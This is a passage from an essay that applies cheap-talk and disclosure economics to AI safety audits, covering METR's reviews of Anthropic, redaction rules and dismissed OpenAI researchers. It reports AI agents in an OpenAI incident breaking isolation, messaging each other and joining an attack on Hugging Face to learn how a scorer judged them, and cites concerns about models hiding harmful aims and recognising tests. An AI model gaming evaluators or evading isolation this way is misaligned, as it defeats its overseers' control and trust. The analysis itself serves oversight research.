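If bad news about cyber risk would instead hurt the auditor four times as much as bad news about biological risk, a plain ranking would no longer be credible, because the auditor would always call the biological risk greater. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's proof shows how to restore credibility. The two risks form the sides of a square, a straight line through the centre divides it, and the auditor reports which side of the line the system is on. Rotating the line by 180 degrees swaps the two answers, so an auditor that preferred one answer before the rotation would prefer the other after it. If the line turns gradually, the auditor must be indifferent at some angle in between, and a line at that angle gives it no reason to lie.

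With weights of 4 on the cyber risk and 1 on the biological risk, one answer leads the public to estimate the cyber risk at 0.56 and the biological risk at 0.26. The other leads to estimates of 0.44 and 0.74. The weighted total is 2.5 either way. The answer removes 69% of the variance for the biological risk but only 4% for the cyber risk, so the public learns least from a credible comparison about the risk that the auditor most wants to play down.

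An auditor who can make a credible comparison may not want to. Suppose the public blocks a system if either of two risks looks too high. Ranking the risks raises the public's estimate of the higher one from 1/2 to 2/3, so an auditor hoping for approval would rather say nothing informative. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a similar problem for a politician who needs the support of two groups of voters with different interests, since a message that attracts one group drives away the other. An auditor whose client needs the approval of only one group, such as a single insurer, has more reason to be informative.

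#### Recommending one version over another

Comparisons can also cover options, such as which version of a model to release. Lipnowski and Ravid use the example of a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, and their numbers carry over to audits. Suppose a developer has a large and a small version of a model, and exactly one is safe, with equal odds of it being either. The public allows a version if it is more than 75% sure that the version is safe, and is indifferent at exactly 75%. The auditor gains 2 if the public allows the large version, 1 if it allows the small one, and nothing if it refuses both.

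If the public followed every recommendation, the auditor would always recommend the large version. In the stable arrangement, the auditor recommends the large version whenever that is the safe one, and also in a third of the cases where the small one is safe. It is therefore always right when it recommends the small version, and right 75% of the time when it recommends the large one. The public follows a recommendation of the large version half the time, so the auditor expects to gain 1 from either recommendation and has no reason to change what it does. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude more generally that such advisers become credible by making their self-serving messages less informative.

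This kind of credibility requires the public to know roughly what the auditor wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that some communication remains possible if the auditor could have any of several sets of motives, as long as there are more risks than sets of motives. Recommendations are also less reliable when the auditor and the public disagree about whether to release anything at all. An auditor that wants a release is tempted to recommend the version that most reassures the public over a better one. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that some distortion is unavoidable if the disagreement is serious.

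### People in experiments tell more truth than the theory predicts

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. A sender learned a hidden number with five possible values and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. The receiver did best by matching the number, while the sender did best when the receiver's action was higher than the number. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when this conflict of interest was greater. But their messages were consistently more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts. Average payoffs for both sides were still very close to the predicted ones, so the extra honesty is not evidence that receivers ended up much better off.

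Later experiments found the same pattern. Minozzi and Woon, in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, summarize 25 years of research and find little or no support for the prediction that senders report ranges. Senders tend to add something to the true value. In the earlier example, they would behave like the auditor that finds 0.50 and reports 0.54, without going on to 0.58. A receiver who knows how much they add can subtract it and recover the true value.

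Whether professional auditors would be as informative as the participants depends on why the participants revealed so much. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two explanations. People's preferences may differ from those in the theory, for example because they dislike lying, or they may think only a few steps ahead. Someone who starts from the truth and reasons only one or two steps towards exploiting the listener's trust will still reveal much of what they know. A dislike of lying could well persist in an auditor's daily work, but limited reasoning might not, because auditors have time to plan and can learn from previous reports.

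Some evidence supports the second explanation. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had participants in Taiwan play a game with five possible values and a simpler one with three. Participants revealed more than theory predicts in the five-value game, but their behaviour was closer to the prediction in the simpler one. If people exploit a conflict of interest more fully when they understand it better, experienced auditors may reveal less than laboratory volunteers.

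AI systems are also more truthful than predicted, which may matter because auditors have begun to delegate some of their analysis to AI agents. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the role of the auditor in the model above, with s uniform between 0 and 1 and a leaning b from 0 to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. Under ordinary instructions, the models mostly reported s + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of s + b. On a scale from 0 (no information about s) to 1 (full information), the messages at b = 0.12 scored 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the best equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

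Some of the models could act strategically. When the researchers told them how many ranges the best equilibrium had, the strongest model stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages. However, the researchers fitted their simulated reader to each model's messages, so it corrected any constant exaggeration and the models could gain nothing by being vague. An auditor has more to gain from exaggerating if its readers take its words at face value.

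People don't always reveal more than theory predicts. In an experiment, Frechette (2017) varied whether receivers could verify information and whether senders could commit in advance to a way of reporting. Senders conveyed more than predicted when the information was verifiable, but less when it wasn't. This doesn't contradict Cai and Wang's result, because theory predicts that senders will convey more when they can commit. But readers can't count on auditors to be more informative than theory predicts in every setting.

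The extra honesty is most useful to readers who know the size of the auditor's bias. Suppose an auditor always adds 0.12 to what it finds. A reader who knows this can recover s exactly, but one who thinks the auditor adds only 0.04 will overestimate every system's safety by 0.08. A reader who knows only the direction of the bias can't tell how much to subtract.

### Whether an audit is cheap talk

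Auditors could object that the theory of cheap talk doesn't apply to them, because their reports contain evidence that others can check and a false report may expose them to legal claims. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik observes that most theories of communication assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie freely. His model covers the intermediate case, in which people can lie but lying is costly. This describes an audit report better than pure cheap talk does.

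How much an auditor's statement can convey depends on what the auditor risks by lying about it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, its model becomes arbitrarily close to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. An auditor takes a serious risk if it invents a test result, because someone may repeat the test, but it risks very little by calling a danger "low", because the word has no agreed number attached to it and the public rarely learns the true risk. A report's conclusion can therefore be almost cheap talk even when its detailed findings would be risky to falsify.

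In its May 2026 review of Anthropic, METR relied partly on whether anyone had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. Outsiders can check that, but they have no comparable way to check METR's judgement that this and its other evidence were enough to call the risk "very low".

Checkable evidence also changes how much an auditor's opinion can add. Suppose tests have shown that a system's safety lies between 0.6 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. The earlier derivation still works, but the ranges must now add up to 0.3 instead of 1, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 0.3. An auditor with b = 0.04 can still report two ranges, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.67 to 0.90. Its opinion removes 54% of the remaining variance, compared with 84% when there was no other evidence. An auditor with b = 0.12 could report two ranges without the tests, but its opinion can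 now add nothing.

The public is still much better off with the tests. Its average loss is 0.0075 if it has only the tests, and 0.035 if it has only the opinion of the auditor with b = 0.12. But the same bias matters more once the tests have reduced the uncertainty, because it is larger relative to the uncertainty that remains. A biased auditor's overall opinion can therefore add less when readers can learn more from the audit's checkable results.

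## Findings that others can check, and findings that are left out

A checkable finding is a result, such as a test score, that an auditor can withhold but can't falsify without risking exposure. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions even a heavily biased party will publish every such finding. Both papers are about sellers who know more than their customers about a product's quality, but the argument applies equally to auditors.

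### Why readers can treat silence as bad news

Suppose again that a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A lenient auditor has measured it exactly and wants readers to believe it is as high as possible. The auditor can publish the true result or stay silent.

1. If readers drew no conclusion from silence, they would keep their estimate of 0.5. An auditor with any result above 0.5 would then gain by publishing it.
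2. Readers know this, so they conclude that a silent auditor has a result below 0.5, or 0.25 on average. Now an auditor with a result above 0.25 also gains by publishing.
3. Readers lower their estimate again, to 0.125, and the auditor publishes anything above that. The steps continue until silence implies a safety of 0, and the auditor can no longer gain by it.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it doesn't depend on how biased the auditor is. In the cheap-talk model, an auditor with a bias of 0.25 could convey nothing through its opinion, but it would reveal everything if readers could check its findings. A strict auditor would also publish everything, because readers would take its silence to mean that the system was perfectly safe.

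Readers have to know which way the auditor leans. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it is lenient and a 10% chance that it is strict. Silence may now come from a lenient auditor with a bad result or from a strict one with a good result, so the process stops early. Readers estimate a safety of 0.25 after silence, a lenient auditor withholds results below 0.25, and a strict one withholds results above it. Overall, 30% of results stay hidden, and that share rises to half if the two leanings are equally likely. An auditor whose leaning is in dispute can therefore hide findings that it would have to publish if everyone knew its leaning.

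### How a legitimate reason for silence protects bad results

Unravelling also requires readers to know that the auditor has a result it could publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered company managers who sometimes have nothing to disclose. Investors can't distinguish them from managers hiding bad news, so some bad news stays hidden. An auditor may likewise be silent because a test failed to produce a result, or because the result would help an attacker or a competitor.

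Let q be the probability that the auditor has such an innocent reason, and suppose for now that the reason is unrelated to how good the result is.

1. If readers estimate a safety of t after silence, a lenient auditor that is free to publish will publish only results above t.
2. Innocent silence has probability q, and the results behind it average 1/2. Silence that hides a bad result has probability (1 − q)t, and those results average t/2.
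3. The readers' estimate has to be the average over both kinds of silence, so t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].
4. Rearranging gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is t = √q/(1 + √q).

The probability of silence is √q, and a share 1 − √q of silences hide a bad result. The last column of the table gives the share of readers' uncertainty that the audit removes, measured by variance as before.

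| Chance of an innocent reason (q) | Results the auditor hides if it can | Silences that hide a bad result | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | worst 9% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.05 | worst 18% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.25 | worst 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 0.50 | worst 41% | 29% | 31% |
| 0.80 | worst 47% | 11% | 11% |

When q is 0.05, the auditor has an innocent reason to withhold a finding in only 5% of audits, but hides a bad result in another 17%. As innocent reasons become more common, readers rightly become less suspicious of each silence, which lets the auditor hide more. Checkable findings are more informative than opinions only if withholding is uncommon. At q = 0.5, they remove only 31% of the variance, while the bare opinion of an auditor with a leaning of 0.12 could remove 58%.

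A trade secret can also keep bad results hidden even when readers know exactly what the secret is worth. Suppose publishing a result harms the developer as much as a 0.1 drop in public trust. The developer will then publish a result only if it is more than 0.1 above what readers would estimate if they saw nothing. Results between 0 and 0.2 stay hidden, and readers who see nothing estimate 0.1.

Which findings are left out depends on who decides. Dye's formula describes someone who always wants more trust, as a developer might. An auditor with a leaning of only 0.04 wants slightly too much trust for every system, but it doesn't want the public to rely on a very dangerous one. At q = 0.05, this auditor would hide only results between 0.36 and 0.44 and would publish all the worst ones. A developer with the same excuse would hide everything below 0.18. So if a mildly lenient auditor lets the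 developer control redactions, the public loses the worst results, which are the ones it needs most.

### People read too little into silence

In the theory, readers are as suspicious of silence as they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or send nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

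Senders showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high on average, so senders with low numbers were right to expect a profit from hiding them. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the message is blank. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical.

Readers of AI audits seldom get that feedback, because nobody later shows them the missing result. Their guesses could be far off. If readers ignored silence altogether, a lenient auditor would hide every result below 0.5, and readers would estimate the hidden results at 0.5 when their true average was 0.25. The experiment used students and small sums, and a professional investor or insurer may be more suspicious. However, most people who hear about an audit never see a list of what the auditor could have published.

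### What readers should infer from a redaction

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but in AI safety they are often stronger when a finding is worse. A developer has little need to withhold its model's answers to questions about weapons if those answers are useless. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is more useful to competitors if the speed-up is large.

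A redaction can therefore be evidence of danger even when it is made for legitimate security reasons. Suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous, and that an auditor has to redact a key result for 50% of dangerous systems but only 10% of safe ones. The redaction then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to 36%.

Readers can make this inference only if they can see that something is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not fully meet that condition. METR disclosed that any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. It also disclosed that it noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its claims were removed without notice. METR said it allowed silent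 withdrawal partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

If a developer can drop out of an audit without anyone knowing it took part, innocent explanations for a missing report become far more plausible. Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a developer was never audited, and then see no report on it. They are right to conclude almost nothing, since only 11% of such missing reports follow a bad result. But a developer that was audited could then drop out after any result in the worst 47% and be no worse off. Announcing each audit before it starts would rule out the explanation that no audit took place, even if the auditor published no more evidence than before.

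### What METR's reviews let readers check

Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them are the longest public record of how such omissions work in practice. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR accepted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, though it thought the models might have learned to keep harmful aims out of their written reasoning. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and data from earlier tests.

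Anthropic redacted small passages, mostly about how it trains its models and how they differ, and marked each redaction in the public text. METR approved of the redactions after considering their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and their effect on METR's own disagreements with the report. The only redactions it called material concerned how much more computing power had effectively gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates, so on this point the public had to trust Anthropic's figures as well as METR's judgement.

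In reply to METR's checklist of assumptions, Anthropic first stated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one, who broadly confirmed them. Readers can see the questions but not the answers, which METR could not publish. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to inspect the review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

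An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with many of the old issues, and some of the remaining ones were new. This improved Anthropic's report, but readers saw the company's argument after an outside expert had helped repair it, so they had less chance to judge how carefully Anthropic reasons without correction. For the next report, METR (2026) changed its practice by publishing separate reviews of the version it first received and of a revised version, and it recommended that readers use the first.

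That next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again accepted Anthropic's verdict, this time that the risk was very low. METR had two major disagreements. It worried that the model might recognize tests, and it argued that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a small survey of its own employees. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model could not have hidden harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

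METR again saw the full report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The public version had five marked redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and suggested a more precise label for the public safety redaction. It also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

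Anthropic's private answers to METR contained information that its report left out. For example, Anthropic told METR that an automated check for worrying incentives in the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had looked at those tasks themselves. Along with other private information, this led METR to downgrade a significant objection to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at carrying out covert tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR published these examples but did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave each private answer out of its report. These omissions were not among the five marked redactions, so a reader who counted only those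 would have missed them.

In the May 2026 review of the risk that AI would automate research, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. METR objected to the staff survey and pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR had seen an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions with details of how staff had followed up the answers. This access allowed METR to find that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An outsider with only the summary would have had no obvious way to discover the error, but Anthropic would have had difficulty denying it once METR had described it. A critical finding can therefore be useful to the public even if only the developer and the auditor can check it directly, because the developer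 has a strong reason to expose a false accusation. This protection against false findings is much weaker when the findings are favourable, since neither party has a reason to object.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. The report did not review a company's argument or give an overall level of risk.

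The investigators worked without payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Reuters reported that OpenAI provided a more complete set only on the last of three visits, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Readers could compare the findings with OpenAI's own account, published the same day, but could not inspect the transcripts. OpenAI had also based its account partly on the investigators' work, so the two accounts were less independent than they appeared.

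Some omissions followed from the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators listed these limits, so readers can tell that the report does not assess how well OpenAI handled the incident.

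OpenAI could redact any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. A commenter on the report's online copy argued that nobody should call the result independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and decline to invite the investigators again.

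The objection applies more strongly to the report's tone than to its counts, so readers should rely more on the counts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in smaller numbers than 1,200 and 700, so their publication is evidence that it didn't use its power to redact everything embarrassing. But readers can't tell how much milder the wording became. According to Reuters, the investigators acknowledged that while drafting and editing they considered the risk that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

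### Who decides what an auditor can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of its negotiations. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

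The companies' public replies left them considerable control over evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The companies worried, among other things, that evaluators might pass secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

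Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may publicly question these redactions if it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The French technology site Clubic adds that the parties fixed the categories in advance, and that METR staff outside the team can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

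Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. The company has three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR has reached the top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is at the lowest tier, so the public may learn its conclusions on one of the most dangerous subjects only if Anthropic approves their release.

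#### How much the right to object is worth

METR's right to question redactions could help readers tell which ones protect real secrets and which are self-serving. If METR objected to every self-serving redaction and to no others, Anthropic would gain nothing by making self-serving redactions. But the benefit depends heavily on how often METR uses this right.

In Dye's model with q = 0.05, a developer hides the worst 18% of results if nobody can object. If METR objects to half of the self-serving redactions, without revealing the results, and readers know this, the developer still gains by hiding the worst 16%. If METR objects to nine in ten, the hidden share falls to 8%. Readers also learn from each objection that the redacted result was bad, so they learn more than these percentages suggest. Still, an auditor that objects only in flagrant cases will deter very little. METR was reluctant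 to contest redactions in its Frontier Risk Report because it needed good relations with developers, and it still needs them.

Others have proposed similar or stronger rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. Such a reviewer would have less reason than METR to fear losing access, and could reject excuses for withholding information before publication. But the reviewer would have to see the secrets, which developers may resist, and readers would need to know the reviewer's own leaning.

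#### The first assessment under high access

Three weeks later, METR published an early test of the new arrangements, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

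Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is better than an unmarked omission, but they can't check whether it supports METR's verdict. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. METR learned more from its deep access, but its verdict also came to depend on evidence that few others could see, so for the public a large part of the assessment is close to cheap talk.

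METR published a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement counts in favour of the terms, because a developer with a veto might have wanted to suppress it.

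The assessment also showed how a true statement can omit most of the important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

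Milgrom's argument applies to vague statements like Anthropic's as well as to silence. A company that wants to appear slower would say "less than 1.5" rather than "less than 2" if that were true. A fully sceptical reader should therefore have assumed a figure just under 2, which was almost exactly right, while a trusting reader who imagined a factor of 1.5 would have been well below the true figure. But Anthropic may have been vague for an innocent reason, such as its own uncertainty or a wish to keep the number from competitors, so the wording alone doesn't prove that it meant to mislead.

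### Employees who tell auditors what exists

An auditor can't ask for a document or object to its omission without knowing it exists, so it depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but not what he had said wrong or when. He added that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason.

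Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied ever sharing any. Both men feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from its relationship with METR.

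OpenAI denied the account given by the three safety researchers it fired. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization but gave no details.

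The public can't settle this dispute from what either side has released. An employer can have legal or security reasons not to describe such a case, so OpenAI's failure to give details isn't necessarily an admission that it has no good evidence. The researchers can report what OpenAI told them but can't prove why it acted. As in Dye's model, readers should become somewhat more suspicious, but not certain, when an innocent reason for silence is plausible.

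The dismissals could make audits less informative even if OpenAI's account is correct. Other employees know that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues and that, according to two of them, it cited their contact with outside safety organizations. But employees don't know exactly which conduct led to the dismissals, so their safest response is to tell auditors less than the rules allow. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers said that former colleagues had already become afraid, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

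Formal access rights only partly protect against this. Reuters reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. A written list of what staff may tell an auditor, agreed before the audit, would protect them better than encouragement, because an employee accused of saying too much could point to the list.

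## Whether disclosing an auditor's bias makes its audits more informative

Economists have found cases in which readers learn least from an auditor when its bias is common knowledge, rather than hidden or known to only a few readers. Disclosure rules are meant to make the bias common knowledge, on the assumption that readers will then learn the most.

### The ordinary case for disclosure

A reader who knows that an auditor adds 0.12 to every safety level can subtract it. An auditor that expects readers to discount its reports also has a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that when public disclosure rules work, it is usually because the people who must disclose change their behaviour, rather than because readers use the information well.

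Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2016), in *Mandatory disclosure*, found that when companies had to disclose their payments to doctors, they paid less for speaking and meals but more for consulting. A disclosure rule for AI auditors could likewise remove some ties between auditors and developers and encourage others, especially if it covered audit fees but not other business.

Readers can discount an audit for the auditor's disclosed bias, but this is less reliable because the auditor can adjust its report in response. In the cheap-talk model, an auditor whose bias is common knowledge exaggerates to offset the discount, and readers discount further, until the auditor can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges a system's safety falls into.

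### How a hidden leaning can make an opinion more precise

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared experts who must disclose their bias with experts who can hide it. In many of the situations they studied, both the expert and the person receiving the advice can be better off when the bias is hidden.

As before, a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the public wants its trust to match the system's safety. A lenient auditor wants trust to be 0.12 higher than safety, and a strict one wants it to be 0.12 lower. The public knows the auditor is equally likely to be lenient or strict, but only the auditor knows which it is.

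1. Suppose the public takes the auditor's number at face value. A lenient auditor that finds a safety of 0.48 will report 0.60, and so will a strict auditor that finds 0.72. Both get exactly the trust they want.
2. When the public hears 0.60, it knows that the true value is either 0.48 or 0.72, with equal odds. The average is 0.60, so the public is right to take the number at face value.
3. Since the public doesn't discount the number, the auditor gains nothing by exaggerating further.
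4. The ends of the scale need separate treatment. A strict auditor that finds anything below 0.24 reports 0.12, which is the average of that range. A lenient auditor that finds anything above 0.76 reports 0.88, for the same reason. The public treats any more extreme number as if it were 0.12 or 0.88.

The public's average loss is 0.012 if it doesn't know which way the auditor leans, compared with 0.035 if it knows and the two sides reach the best equilibrium. The auditor's loss falls even more without this disclosure, from 0.050 to 0.005.

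A single reader who secretly learns the direction of the auditor's bias does even better. An insurer that discovers the auditor is lenient can subtract 0.12 from the 0.60 and recover the true value of 0.48, because the auditor is still writing for readers who don't know it is lenient. The table shows the share of uncertainty, again measured by variance, that the opinion removes in each of the three situations.

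| Size of the leaning | Everyone knows the direction | Only the auditor knows | For one reader who secretly knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.12 | 58% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 10% | 49% |

The insurer keeps its advantage only as long as the auditor doesn't adapt. If the insurer publishes what it knows, the second column applies to everyone, and the insurer ends up worse informed than before.

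Hiding the direction of the auditor's bias also helps when the auditor uses words instead of numbers. Suppose the bias is 0.20 and the auditor can say only "lower" or "upper". If everyone knows the auditor is lenient, it says "upper" for any safety above 0.10, so the word conveys little. If the direction is hidden, a lenient auditor says "upper" above 0.30 and a strict one above 0.70. The opinion then explains 53% of the variance in safety, compared with 27% when the auditor is known to be lenient.

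#### The assumptions behind the result

The exaggerations cancel because they go in opposite directions and are equally likely. If the public thought there was a 90% chance that the auditor was lenient, it would respond to a report of 0.60 with an estimate of about 0.50. A lenient auditor would then have a reason to exaggerate more, and the public could no longer take reports at face value. Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* found that the person receiving advice is better off when the two directions of bias are closer to equally likely and when the bias is smaller.

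Li concluded that disclosure never benefits either side when the direction of the bias is unknown, whereas Li and Madarász claim only that hiding the bias helps in "many scenarios". They also find that when experts differ in how biased they are, hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate more precisely. It may do the same for the less biased one if the two lean in different directions. An auditor with a slight leaning could therefore be worse off if it can't be told apart from a very lenient one.

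The value of disclosure also depends on the public's attitude to errors. According to *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), a person receiving advice may prefer not to know the adviser's bias if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones. In the example above, the loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error makes it four times as bad.

The finding that disclosure can make an expert's report less informative applies to reports on a single quantity, such as overall risk. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) is more favourable to disclosure when experts compare several quantities and want the same thing whatever the facts. Disclosing an auditor's interests could therefore make its comparison of cyber and biological risks more believable but its opinion about the total less informative.

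The public in this model knows that the auditor is biased and how likely it is to be lenient or strict. A public that has never considered bias will take a lenient auditor's 0.60 at face value, and with no strict auditor to balance the error, it will trust every system too much.

#### Why auditors can't simply announce their leaning

An auditor's statement about its own bias may be no more credible than its opinion about safety. Bhattacharjee and colleagues modelled an expert who makes an uncheckable statement about its bias before learning the facts. They found no useful equilibrium in which a lone expert always told the truth about its bias. The more biased expert wants to pass for the less biased one to get more favourable decisions. Rewarding a confession of strong bias with a more detailed exchange afterwards doesn't solve this, because a reward large enough to make the more biased expert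 honest would also tempt the less biased one to confess falsely. Truthful statements became possible when two experts competed for the job.

A disclosure rule therefore has to cover facts that someone can check, such as shareholdings, contracts and jobs, rather than an auditor's own description of how cautious it is.

### Disclosure when the findings are checkable

Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, studied an expert who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. As in Dye's model of managers, the expert sometimes has nothing to publish. The expert's bias is again upwards or downwards, and the size of the bias is common knowledge. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but its main calculations are easy to check.

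Suppose an auditor has no result to publish in 5% of audits and has a bias of 0.12, equally likely to be toward leniency or strictness. If the public doesn't know the direction of the bias, it cannot infer from the auditor's silence whether the result was good or bad, so it estimates a safety of 0.50. A lenient auditor then hides results between 0.26 and 0.50, while a strict one hides results between 0.50 and 0.74.

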